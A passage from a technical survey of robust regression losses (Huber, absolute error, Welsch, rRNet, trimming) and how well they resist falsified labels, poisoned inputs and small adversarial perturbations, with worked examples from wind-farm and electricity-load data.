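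Dependence between points can also make a result fragile. Azar and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of their night-time lights. Reversing its main coefficient required deleting 110 of the 3,895 points under squared error and 170 under the Huber loss. The deleted points came disproportionately from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years.

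These counts are all upper limits, because deleting one point at a time may miss a smaller set that would reverse the sign. The true ratios between the two losses' counts could therefore differ somewhat from those in the table.

### Falsified histories in electricity load forecasting

Forecasters of electricity demand, or load, train their models on past demand, which an attacker could falsify. Hong (2018), in *Robust regression models for load forecasting*, describes work with Jian Luo and Shu-Cherng Fang. After finding that four standard forecasting models failed badly on falsified histories, they tested three robust regression methods, and the one based on absolute error performed best.

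In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained models on two years of hourly load data from a 2012 forecasting competition, after altering the load in a random share of the hours. They then tested the models on an unaltered third year. The table shows the average percentage error of the forecasts when the alterations were normally distributed, with a mean increase of 50% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

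| Hours altered | Squared error | Absolute error | Bisquare | Weighted support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.30 | 5.38 |
| 40% | 17.41 | 5.19 | 5.23 | 5.27 |
| 50% | 22.66 | 5.97 | 10.44 | 5.60 |
| 60% | 27.36 | 10.35 | 21.93 | 5.81 |
| 70% | 32.52 | 20.56 | 29.19 | 9.58 |
| 80% | 37.20 | 31.18 | 35.27 | 19.28 |

Luo and colleagues tested absolute-error regression, which Huber regression approaches as δ shrinks, but not Huber regression itself. With 40% of the hours altered, absolute-error regression forecast as well as it did on clean data, while the forecast error of squared-error regression more than tripled. On clean data, the forecast error of absolute-error regression was only 0.11 percentage points higher than that of squared-error regression. The bisquare method, which ignores points with very large residuals, did about as well as absolute-error regression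 at 40% but much worse at 50% and 60%.

Absolute error begins to fail at about the expected point, when 60% of the hours are altered. Roughly 16% of the random alterations lowered the load instead of raising it, so about half of all hours then had inflated values. The attacker chose hours without looking at the data, but Norman and colleagues' guarantee for oblivious attacks does not help here because inflating the loads raises their overall level, and even an oblivious attacker can falsify that part of a model.

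Another test by Luo and colleagues shows that the direction of false labels can matter more than their size. They altered the load in 70% of the hours, kept the mean increase at 50%, and raised the standard deviation from 25 to 150 percentage points. This made the alterations larger on average, but more of them lowered the load. The forecast error under absolute error fell from 31.77% to 6.82%, because each altered label pulls equally hard whatever its size, and the upward and downward pulls offset each other. Under squared error it stayed at about 32% because the mean increase had not changed.

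The weighted support vector model was the most accurate in the table when half or more of the hours were altered. Like Kim and Lavaei's two-stage method, it starts with an absolute-error fit and uses the residuals to identify suspicious points. It then gives those points less weight in a second fit.

Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, did test the Huber loss on data from the same competition. They compared the classic version, which sets δ to about twice the median absolute residual, with one that sets δ so that a fixed percentage of points always lies on the linear part. The attacks either scaled up the load in random hours or made it ramp up and down over whole periods. When the attacker altered many hours or changed them by a large amount, the fixed-percentage version had a much lower forecast error, provided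 the percentage was well chosen. This is likely because false labels increase the median absolute residual, which raises δ in the classic version and gives the attacker more influence.

The same group later replaced down-weighting with trimming. In *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022) discard observations according to their residuals, which removes the discarded observations' pull on the fit instead of capping it.

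## Poisoned training inputs, where the defence fails

The Huber loss caps the size of each training point's gradient in a linear model at δ|x|. This limits the damage from false labels, but not from an attacker who can also choose the input x, because a larger x raises the cap.

### One distant point

Suppose nine honest training points lie at (1, 1) and an attacker adds a tenth at (100, 0). The model is again a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, and the correct slope is 1. Squared error gives

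w = 9/(9 + 100²) ≈ 0.0009

so the model predicts almost zero where it should predict 1. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives exactly the same slope. On this line, each honest point has a residual of 0.9991 and the false point has a residual of −0.09. None of them exceeds δ, so for all ten points the Huber loss is simply squared error.

The Huber loss reduces a point's influence only when its residual is large, and here the clean points have the large residuals. Lowering δ therefore makes the fit worse. With δ = 0.1, the loss caps the influence of the clean points but not of the poisoned one, and the slope falls to 0.00009. The Pseudo-Huber loss with δ = 1 gives a slope of 0.0006.

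The table shows the fitted slope as the false point moves outwards.

| False point | Squared error | Huber, δ = 1 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| (100, 0) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |

The Huber loss helps only when the false input is between about 1.15 and 7.85. With absolute error, the false point has no effect on the fit until its input exceeds 9, the sum of the honest inputs, after which the fit passes through the false point.

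### Why the breakdown point is zero

The attacker can also choose which wrong slope the model learns. Suppose the false point lies at (X, cX), on a line of slope c. The nine honest points have a combined pull of at most 9δ, so at the best fit the false point's pull is also at most 9δ. When X is large, the false point's residual must therefore be at most 9δ/X, so the fitted slope is within 9δ/X² of c.

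For example, a false point at (100, 100,000) lies on a line of slope 1,000. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives a slope of 999.999, which is closer to the attacker's choice than the 999.1 that squared error gives.

Because c can be any number, a single false point can push the slope arbitrarily far. Adding clean points does not prevent this, since the attacker can always choose a larger X. The attacker needs to corrupt only one point in n, a share that tends to zero as the dataset grows. The same argument covers absolute error, the Pseudo-Huber loss and other convex losses with a single minimum at zero. Under any of them, a point's pull never fades as its residual grows, so a distant enough point pulls the line close to it. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* credits Werner (2024) with the general result that training with convex losses has an asymptotic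 breakdown point of zero when leverage points are present.

The argument depends on inputs having no limits. A wind farm operator could reject any record with a wind speed of 1,000 metres per second. An attacker restricted to plausible values would need more than one false point.

### Poisoning within the normal range

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested this more restricted attacker in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. They scaled all features and labels to between 0 and 1 and kept the false points within the same limits. Their three datasets covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. The false points made up 4% to 20% of the training data.

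Their optimised attack starts with copies of randomly chosen training points and usually moves each label to the far end of its range. It then calculates how a small change to each false point would affect the retrained model's error, and moves the point in the direction that increases this error. Most versions adjust both the input and the label. For a linear model, a formula gives the effect on the retrained weights, so the attacker does not need to retrain the model for every possible change.

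The damage was severe. With 20% poisoning, the attack changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. (The model was LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights.)

On house price data, the attack multiplied the MSE of ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, by 60. Jagielski and colleagues then tried Huber regression with five thresholds (1.1, 1.25, 1.35, 1.5 and 2). With the best threshold, its error was 3.28 times that of the undefended poisoned model. RANSAC, an older robust method that fits models to random subsets of the data to find one with few outliers, did better, but its error was still 4.66 times that of the unpoisoned model.

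Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to the false points' resemblance to normal data, which causes methods designed for outliers to miss them. Their example is a simpler attack that draws inputs from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and sets the label to whichever extreme does more damage. But Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that real data points rarely have all their features at the extremes. And the defence that worked best for Jagielski and colleagues removes points with large residuals, so it could hardly have succeeded if the false points had lain close to the correct model.

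It seems more likely that the false points pulled the fit towards themselves, as in the example with ten points, until their residuals were no longer unusually large. This would explain why the Huber loss did not help. It may have made the fit worse by capping the pull of genuine points, as the smaller δ did in that example. Differences in regularisation could also have contributed, because the house-price model had 275 features and only about 470 genuine training points.

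### TRIM and its later tests

The successful defence, TRIM, fits the model to only part of the data. The defender specifies the number n of clean points in the training set, and TRIM then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to a random subset of n points.
2. Calculate the residuals of all the points, including those outside the subset.
3. Refit the model to the n points with the smallest residuals, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

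Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM with ridge regression and LASSO, and its error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. They also prove a bound that holds however the attacker chooses the false points. If the training set has n clean points and αn false ones, the best possible subset of n points gives a model whose MSE on at least (1 − α)n of the clean points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the training loss without poisoning. When 20% of the whole training set is false, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The bound does not cover the remaining clean points, and TRIM may not find the best subset.

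TRIM can fail on the ten-point example. If it keeps nine points, its random starting subset includes the false point nine times out of ten. When that happens, the first fit has a slope of 0.0008 and the false point has the smallest residual, so TRIM never removes it. Trying several random starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would solve the problem here. But if 20 of 100 points were false, a random subset of 80 would almost never exclude them all.

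The starting subset also mattered in the original experiments. In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) found that the published code placed the false points after the clean ones and started TRIM on the first n rows, which were exactly the clean data.

Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows and repeated the test with the same kind of optimised attack, using up to 20% false points. The table shows how each defence changed the average error compared with undefended ridge regression, under the stronger of two versions of the attack. The last column shows results for their own defence, which gives less weight to unusual inputs.

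| Dataset | Features | Huber | TRIM | Input weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | +99.8% | −38.1% | −66.8% |
| Radio transmissions | 111 | +28.6% | +31.8% | +0.3% |
| Loans | 88 | +22.2% | −1.6% | −12.2% |
| Electricity grid | 12 | −7.2% | −6.7% | −2.8% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −35.6% | −86.2% | −76.1% |

TRIM still helped on four of the five datasets, but on the simulated radio transmissions it did worse than no defence. Huber regression increased the error on all three datasets with many features and reduced it on the two with few. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise across many features makes false points harder to distinguish from genuine ones. More features also give an attacker more ways to construct an unusual input.

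TRIM's second weakness is that it needs an estimate of how many points are false, which a defender rarely knows. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. The error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. Lower rates left false points in the data, while higher ones removed useful honest points. Their version, iTrim, tries increasing rates and stops when removing more points barely reduces the training loss. On 26 datasets, it consistently did better than TRIM with an assumed rate of 14%.

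However, the attack in that comparison pairs real inputs with labels from the opposite end of the range, so it creates no unusual inputs. Huber regression hardly needed a defence against it. With 2% false points in the warfarin data, Huber regression's mean absolute error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, while ridge regression's rose from 8.49 to 10.99. The results therefore do not show how well iTrim would find false points with distant inputs.

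Müller and colleagues also tried the simpler attack, which rounds features to 0 or 1, on neural networks. With 10% false points, the network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. They explain that a flexible model can fit the false points in the corners without changing its predictions elsewhere. Because a straight line cannot do this, the leverage example overstates the danger for flexible models.

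### Giving unusual inputs less weight

Since the unlimited pull comes from x, another repair is to reduce the weight of points with distant inputs. Two classic versions, named after the statistician Colin Mallows and the electrical engineer Fred Schweppe, use a weight v(x) that shrinks as x becomes more unusual. A point's pull on the slope becomes

- v(x) · ψ(r) · x in the Mallows version
- v(x) · ψ(r/v(x)) · x in the Schweppe version

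Setting v(x) = 1/|x| for inputs larger than 1 limits the pull of the false point at (100, 0) to δ in both versions. With δ = 1, the fitted slope is 0.89 instead of 0.0009.

The Mallows and Schweppe versions treat accurate distant points differently. At x = 100, the Mallows version reduces a point's pull by a factor of 100, regardless of its residual. The Schweppe version leaves the pull unchanged while the residual is below δ · v(x), which is 0.01 here, and caps the pull for larger residuals.

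Giving less weight to points with distant inputs makes the slope estimate less precise when those points are unpoisoned, because they carry a lot of information about the slope. If the tenth point were unpoisoned and the labels had noise with standard deviation 1, minimising squared error would estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.010. Giving that point a hundredth of its usual weight would raise the standard error to 0.029.

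These methods also protect less well when there are many features. Maronna, Bustos and Yohai showed in 1979 that the methods' breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1) for p features. For the house-price data, which has 275 features, this limit is less than 0.4%.

Weerasinghe and colleagues' weights use the distances between neighbouring inputs. For each point, they estimate how many dimensions the data fill in its neighbourhood:

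−1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_max))

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of its k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of these distances. They then divide the average estimate for the neighbours by the point's own. False points tend to have a higher ratio, so the method reduces their weight and fits ridge regression to the reweighted data.

The input weights reduced the error in nine of ten tests, which covered both versions of the attack on all five datasets, and raised it by 0.3% in the other. The main loss was still squared error, so the protection came entirely from the weights. However, the attack optimised its false points against ordinary ridge regression. An attacker who knew about the weights might place false points where they look less unusual.

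### Losses whose pull fades

A redescending loss keeps the inputs at full weight but lets a point's pull fall back towards zero when its residual is very large. One example is the Welsch loss, which Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, write as

(1 − exp(−τr²/2))/τ, with derivative ψ(r) = r · exp(−τr²/2)

where a larger τ makes the pull fade sooner. With τ = 1, the pull peaks at 0.61 when the residual is 1 and is only about 0.00002 when it is 5. Tukey's loss, the bisquare method in the load-forecasting tests, reduces the pull to exactly zero beyond a threshold.

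Bounded losses such as the Welsch loss can have a breakdown point as high as 1/2. The Welsch loss of a single point never exceeds 1/τ, so fitting one false point can't compensate for fitting nine correct ones badly. In the ten-point example with τ = 1, the correct slope of 1 gives a total loss of 1, all from the false point, compared with 3.54 for a slope near zero.

Gradient descent may not reach the better solution, because the Welsch loss is not convex and the slope near zero is a local minimum. With small steps, it finds the correct slope if it starts above about 0.03. If it starts from the Huber fit at 0.0009, it moves to 0.0005 and stays there.

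Hammouda and colleagues start from the absolute-error fit. They prove that when only the labels are false, the estimation error matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor, and the bias from false labels disappears if those labels are far enough from the correct values. But in the ten-point example, the absolute-error fit has a slope of zero, so starting from it also leads to the wrong solution. To handle false inputs, Hammouda and colleagues recommend first filtering out suspicious ones with a separate procedure.

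In *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) adjust the cut-off during training. Their algorithm alternates between training the model on a weighted loss and updating each point's weight, which they interpret as the probability that the point is sound. With a truncated loss, it reconstructed a three-dimensional scene from photographs after they corrupted 80% of the training pixels. This again mainly tests the defence against false labels, because they corrupted the pixel colours but left the camera positions correct.

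### A robust method for neural networks

In a neural network, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights takes the place of x, and a point's pull is ψ(r) times that gradient. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* proposes a redescending loss for such networks, called rRNet. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the loss for one training point is

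(σ√(2π))^(−β) · [1/√(1 + β) − ((1 + β)/β) · exp(−βr²/(2σ²))] + 1/β

with β between 0 and 1. As β approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss for normally distributed noise, which is equivalent to squared error when σ is fixed. For any fixed σ and positive β, the pull is proportional to r · exp(−βr²/(2σ²)), so rRNet behaves like the Welsch loss with τ = β/σ². A residual of 5σ has its pull reduced to about 2% of the squared-error pull at β = 0.3, and to almost nothing at β = 1.

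Training alternates between updating the network with σ fixed and updating σ with the network fixed, so the cut-off adapts to the noise. The paper proves that this procedure approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be the best solution.

For every β above zero, a false label has a bounded influence on the network's predictions. The same bound holds for all training inputs if the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is uniformly bounded over them. For a linear model, this gradient is the input itself, so the condition rules out arbitrarily distant inputs.

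The paper also proves that rRNet has a breakdown point of 50%, compared with zero for squared error. The proof keeps every training input fixed and draws a share of the labels at each input from a contaminating distribution that moves towards infinity. The result therefore covers extreme false labels but not inserted leverage points, and it applies to the best possible fit rather than the one that training finds. The Huber loss's breakdown point of zero depends on leverage points, so it can't be compared directly with rRNet's 50%.

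In experiments that went further than the theory, the researchers trained small networks on samples from seven known functions, generating 1,000 datasets for each and corrupting up to 30% of the points at random. They changed only the labels for six functions, but for the seventh they also replaced the inputs, drawing each coordinate from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1. They drew the seventh function's false labels from a distribution centred on 10, although the true function barely exceeds 1.

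The table shows the MSE on clean test data for that function and for one of the others. Because the test labels contain noise, even a perfect model would have an MSE of about 0.0100 in the label test and 0.0025 in the input test.

| Training loss | Labels, 0% false | Labels, 20% false | Inputs and labels, 0% false | Inputs and labels, 20% false | Inputs and labels, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
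| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.2013 | 0.0048 | 0.1335 | 0.2300 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0173 | 0.0052 | 0.1371 | 0.2201 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0243 | 0.0044 | 0.1210 | 0.2244 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.0137 | 0.0066 | 0.0058 | 0.0126 |
| rRNet, β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.1156 | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.0913 |
| rRNet, β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0135 | 0.0045 | 0.0065 | 0.0080 |

With 20% false labels, training with the Huber loss gave an error 88% lower than training with squared error. When the inputs were false as well, the reduction was only 9%. In that case, absolute error did slightly worse than squared error, while Tukey and rRNet performed nearly as well as they did with clean training data. The two tests used different functions and networks, so not all of the difference in Huber's results is due to the inputs, but the difference fits the leverage argument well.

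The results depended heavily on β. With false inputs, β = 0.1 was best at 20% contamination but much worse than β = 0.3 at 30%. On clean data, β = 1 gave an error of 0.0118, more than double the 0.0048 under squared error. The researchers suggest choosing β by cross-validation with a trimmed error, which leaves out the largest errors so that corrupted validation points do not dominate the result.

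Tukey's loss was less reliable than the table suggests. On a spiral-shaped function with 20% false labels, its error was 0.0418, compared with 0.0157 for Huber and 0.0122 for rRNet with β = 0.3. Trimmed squared error did very badly with false inputs (0.4548 at 20%), but this may not be a fair test of trimming. Its errors in the label test above were identical to those of squared error at every contamination level, which suggests the automatic rule for choosing how much to trim removed nothing.

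The researchers also compared the methods on three real datasets (aircraft-wing noise, concrete strength and Boston house prices) without adding corruption. With the best β for each, rRNet had the lowest error on all three, though it barely beat Tukey on wing noise (0.113 against 0.114). The error measure left out the largest 20% of test errors, which favours methods that ignore points they fit badly.

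All these experiments used random corruption. The false inputs were mostly far outside the normal range and had labels far from the true values, which makes them relatively easy for a redescending loss to reject. An attacker who knew the defender was using rRNet could choose less extreme points, with residuals small enough to keep most of their influence on the fit.

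## When the adversary changes every training point slightly

The attackers in the last two sections left most of the training data untouched. Lai and Bayraktar consider an attacker who can alter every point, but only by a small amount on average. In the simplest kind of regression, which estimates a single centre, this attacker can move the Huber estimate further than they can move the mean.

After the logging fault, the wind farm's readings are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 110 megawatts. The mean is 30 and the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 10.33. Suppose an attacker may change the readings by 0.1 in root-mean-square terms. The best attack on the mean adds 0.1 to every reading, which raises the mean by 0.1. The best attack on the Huber estimate leaves the 9 and the 110 alone, because their residuals exceed δ, so their pulls are capped and a small change to either reading would have no effect. The attacker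 can therefore add 0.129 to each of the other three readings, which raises the estimate by 0.129.

The mean is still a far worse estimate of the farm's output. The comparison covers only how far the attack moves each estimate, not how accurate the estimate was before.

### The adversarial influence function

Lai and Bayraktar limit the changes Δ₁, …, Δ_N to the N data points by a budget η:

(|Δ₁|ᵖ + … + |Δ_N|ᵖ)/N ≤ ηᵖ

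With p = 1, this constraint limits the average size of the changes, and with p = 2 it limits their root mean square. As p grows, it approaches a cap of η on each change. The adversarial influence function (AIF) is the largest shift the attacker can cause, divided by η, as η shrinks to zero.

The estimate T is the value at which the pulls ψ(xₙ − T) add up to zero. If the attacker changes each point by a small Δₙ and the estimate moves by ΔT, each residual changes by Δₙ − ΔT. The pulls must still add up to zero, so

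Σ ψ′(rₙ)(Δₙ − ΔT) = 0, which gives ΔT = Σ ψ′(rₙ)Δₙ / Σ ψ′(rₙ)

The shift is a weighted average of the changes, and each point's weight is ψ′, the curvature of the loss at its residual. With p = 2, the best attack changes each point in proportion to its weight, and

AIF = √(average of ψ′(r)²) / (average of ψ′(r))

A root mean square is never smaller than the average, so the AIF is at least 1. It equals 1 only if ψ′ is the same at every data point. Squared error has ψ′ = 1 everywhere, so the mean always attains the minimum. Lai and Bayraktar show that this holds for every p ≥ 1.

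For the Huber loss, ψ′ is 1 in the quadratic zone and 0 in the linear zone. If a share β of the points lies in the quadratic zone, both averages equal β, and the AIF is √β/β = √(1/β). In the wind-farm example β is 3/5, so the AIF is 1.29.

A point in the linear zone pulls on the estimate with the same force when the estimate moves slightly, so it doesn't resist the move. Under squared error, every point's pull grows as the estimate moves away from it. Adding 0.129 to the same three readings would have raised the mean by only 0.077, because the other two readings would have limited the rise.

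For general p, the Huber estimate's AIF is β^(−1/p). If 68% of the points are in the quadratic zone, this is 1.46 for p = 1 and 1.21 for p = 2, but it falls to 1 when the budget caps each change separately. The attacker then cannot shift budget from the points in the linear zone to the others, so the Huber estimate moves no further than the mean.

Absolute error is the extreme case. With an odd number of distinct readings, the best estimate is the median, which depends only on the middle reading. For p = 2, the attacker can use the whole budget to change that reading, so the AIF is √N, which grows without limit as the dataset grows.

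### The trade-off with outliers

Raising δ puts more points in the quadratic zone, which lowers the AIF but lets each outlier move the estimate further. The table shows both effects for a large sample of normally distributed data with standard deviation 1. The outlier effect is the largest value of the influence function, which is δ/β for the Huber loss. For example, an outlier effect of 1.46 means that if 1% of the data were extreme outliers, all on the same side, the estimate would move by about 0.015.

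| Loss | AIF (p = 2) | Outlier effect | Lowest possible AIF for that outlier effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | no limit | 1.25 | no limit |
| Huber, δ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| Huber, δ = 1.345 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared error | 1 | no limit | 1 |

The last column comes from an estimator that Lai and Bayraktar designed to balance the two risks. They set a limit on the outlier effect and find the ψ with the lowest AIF within it. For a symmetric distribution with density f, Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, give its derivative as

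ψ′(r) = max(ν − κ/f(r), 0)

where the limit on the outlier effect determines the constants ν and κ. For normal data, this pull rises most steeply at zero, flattens gradually and reaches a cap at a finite residual. It looks like the Huber ψ with its corners rounded off. The gain over the Huber loss is small: at an outlier effect of 1.46, it lowers the AIF from 1.21 to 1.18.

The Pseudo-Huber loss also has rounded corners, but its AIF is worse than that of a Huber loss with the same outlier effect. With δ = 1, the Pseudo-Huber loss has an AIF of 1.14 and an outlier effect of 1.77. A Huber loss with that outlier effect (δ of about 1.56) has an AIF of 1.07. The Pseudo-Huber pull approaches its cap so slowly that its slope varies a good deal across ordinary residuals, which raises the AIF.

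Discarding extreme readings does not avoid the trade-off either. Lai and Bayraktar calculate that a trimmed mean, which drops a share α of the readings at each end and averages the rest, has an AIF of (1 − 2α)^(−1/p). On normal data, dropping 10% at each end gives an AIF of 1.12 and an outlier effect of 1.60, both the same as for a Huber loss with δ = 1.28.

The Huber loss may be further from the best trade-off when the spread of the data is also unknown. Bayraktar and Lai tested Huber's method for estimating centre and spread together on Laplace-distributed data. Its AIF was higher than the lowest possible for the same outlier effect.

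### Larger changes, and outliers as well

The AIF describes vanishingly small changes, and Lai and Bayraktar leave larger ones to future work. For a single centre, one can calculate the shift from larger changes directly. With a large sample of standard normal data and a root-mean-square budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the mean by 0.10, the Huber estimate with δ = 1 by 0.12 and the median by 0.42. At this budget, the AIF therefore approximates the first two shifts well, but it is infinite for the median and so exaggerates the danger.

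There is also a guarantee for the mean that does not depend on the changes being small. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, consider an adversary who knows the true centre and may change each reading by η in root-mean-square terms. If the readings have standard deviation σ, the mean's expected squared error in the worst case is

(η + σ/√n)²

for n readings, and no other estimator has a lower worst case, whatever the size of η. The worst attack pushes every reading by the same amount, in the direction in which the mean already errs. With 100 readings, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this doubles the mean's error, so its expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04. No estimator can undo such an attack reliably, because data that have all moved together look like data with a different centre.

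This guarantee is of little use if some readings can also change without limit. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, study an adversary who shifts all the points slightly and also replaces a small share of them with arbitrary values. The mean fails against the replaced points. The trimmed mean keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible against the shifts, the replacements and both together. (With many dimensions it takes too long to compute, but Pittas and Pensia prove that a family of faster outlier-resistant algorithms also works.)

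A result stated only "within a constant factor" leaves out the differences that the AIF measures. On normal data, small changes can move the estimate up to 21% further under the Huber loss with δ = 1 than under squared error, but the Huber loss limits the damage from outliers. That seems a good trade-off unless the defender can rule out large errors.

### Linear regression

The result for a single centre also holds for linear regression if the attacker can change only the labels. With one standardised input and residuals that do not depend on it, the AIF of the slope is again 1 under squared error and √(1/β) under the Huber loss. Consistent with this, Chao and Dobriban prove that when the inputs are fixed and the attacker changes only the labels, least squares has the lowest possible worst-case expected squared error in its predictions at the training inputs.

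Bayraktar and Lai let the attacker change the inputs too. They measure the damage by the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, and they average the budget over all the numbers in the dataset. With q features there are m = q + 1 numbers per point, and

AIF = (mN)^(1/p) · max ‖sᵀA⁻¹B‖, using the norm of order p/(p − 1)

For Huber regression, A is the sum of ψ′(rₙ)xₙxₙᵀ over the training points. Each entry of the matrix B is the rate at which the total pull on one weight changes as one label or input value changes. The maximum is over all vectors s whose entries are 1 or −1.

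The case of one feature shows what is new. The slope w responds to small changes in a point's label and input at the rates

- ψ′(r)x / S for the label
- (ψ(r) − wψ′(r)x) / S for the input

where S is the sum of ψ′(r)x² over all points. The rate for the input contains the pull ψ(r) itself. Under squared error, an attacker can therefore change the slope a lot by slightly moving the input of a point that the line fits badly. The Huber loss limits this effect. But points in the linear zone are no longer useless to the attacker, who can still exploit their inputs.

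For a large dataset with a standardised input and symmetric noise that does not depend on it, the formula with p = 2 becomes

AIF² = 2 · [(1 + w²)/β + (average of ψ(r)²)/β²]

Under squared error, β is 1 and the last term is the variance of the noise. The table gives the AIF for a true slope of 1, first with standard normal noise and then with noise ten times as large in a random 5% of the labels.

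| Noise | Attacker can change | Squared error | Huber, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Labels | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Normal | Labels and inputs | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| 5% of labels much noisier | Labels | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 5% of labels much noisier | Labels and inputs | 3.99 | 2.94 |

Squared error has the lower AIF in the first three rows but not in the last, so resisting outliers does not always conflict with resisting small changes. When the data already contain badly fitted points and the attacker can change the inputs, limiting the influence of those points also helps against small changes.

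The robust methods also did better in Bayraktar and Lai's own simulation, which used 500 points with five features and noise of variance 2. It compared least squares with Huber regression and with the Mallows and Schweppe versions, which give unusual inputs less weight. For every δ from 3.05 to 5, all three robust methods had a lower AIF than least squares. The Mallows version had the lowest, and the differences shrank as δ grew.

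This result is hard to interpret because Bayraktar and Lai do not state which p or noise distribution they used. With p = 2 and normal noise, their formula gives the opposite order for these settings, and the AIF of Huber regression is about 1% higher than that of least squares at δ = 3.05. A different p could explain the discrepancy, and so could noise with more extreme values, as in the last row of the table. The simulation therefore does not show that Huber regression is generally safer against small changes.

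### A different quantity with the same name

In *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020), Deng, Dwork and colleagues use the term AIF differently, for the rate at which the learned weights change when a defender switches from ordinary to adversarial training and slowly increases the attack radius. Unlike Lai and Bayraktar's AIF, which describes the damage from an attack, theirs describes a side effect of the defence.

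Their formula is −H⁻¹Φ, where H is the curvature of the average training loss with respect to the weights and Φ is the rate at which the worst-case input changes alter the gradient of that loss. Deng and colleagues use it to estimate how much adversarial training raises the loss on clean data without running the training. The theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes the Huber loss but not the Pseudo-Huber.

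In the earlier example of adversarial training, where the true slope is 1 and the noise is normally distributed, direct calculation gives this rate as −0.80 under squared error and −0.92 under the Huber loss with δ = 1. These figures leave out Deng and colleagues' scaling of the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the rates give predicted slopes of 0.92 and 0.91, close to the 0.92 and 0.90 found earlier.

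Neither version of the AIF measures how vulnerable a trained model is to input attacks. A model with only a single centre makes the same prediction for every input, so changing the input cannot change the prediction, however high the AIF. In the regression example with normal noise, both losses give a slope of 1, so the two models are equally vulnerable to input attacks, even though their AIFs are 2.45 and 2.84.

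## The steepness parameter and the cost on clean data

Raising δ lowers the AIF but gives each outlier more influence on the fit. It also changes a model's accuracy on untampered data. For the five readings that include the logging fault (9, 10, 10, 11 and 110 megawatts), the Huber estimate moves from near the median to the mean as δ grows.

| δ (megawatts) | Huber estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.05 |
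| 1 | 10.33 |
| 10 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 22.5 |
| 80 or more | 30 |

At δ = 80, the bad reading has a residual of exactly 80, so no residual exceeds δ and the Huber loss is squared error. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) gives the corresponding limits for regression, which are least squares when δ is very large and absolute-error regression when δ is very small.

The loss also shrinks with δ, because for small δ it is close to δ|r|. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) therefore divides the Huber loss by δ, so that it approaches |r| instead of zero as δ shrinks. Dividing by a constant does not move the minimum, so both versions give the same fit if training reaches that minimum and the objective contains no other terms.

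### Shape and gradient size

Changing δ changes the shape of the loss, which determines how much each point influences the fit relative to the others. This effect can make the fit resistant to outliers. Changing δ also changes the overall size of the gradient, but that does not make the fit resistant.

Gradient size matters in plain gradient descent, where each step is the learning rate times the average gradient. Suppose training on the five readings starts from a prediction of zero with a learning rate of 0.1. Under squared error, the first step is 3 megawatts, and the prediction is almost 30 after 100 steps. With δ = 1, each step is 0.1 megawatts at first, so the prediction needs 80 steps to reach 8. With δ = 0.1, it reaches only 1 megawatt after 100 steps. If a researcher stopped all three runs there, the model with δ = 0.1 would be undertrained. An undertrained network can be insensitive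 to its inputs because its weights have not grown yet, which could look like robustness.

Dividing the loss by δ speeds up these early steps but also multiplies the curvature near zero by 1/δ, so a learning rate that worked before may overshoot the minimum.

Adam, the optimiser used in many neural-network experiments, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in the loss largely cancels out. The factor still matters if it scales only part of the objective, for example when there is a separate penalty on the weights or when δ differs between training examples.

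In *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers*, Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe robustness as a lower learning rate for points with large errors. This is accurate as long as the rate is lower only for those points. Lowering it for every point would slow training without making the final fit more robust.

### Units and library defaults

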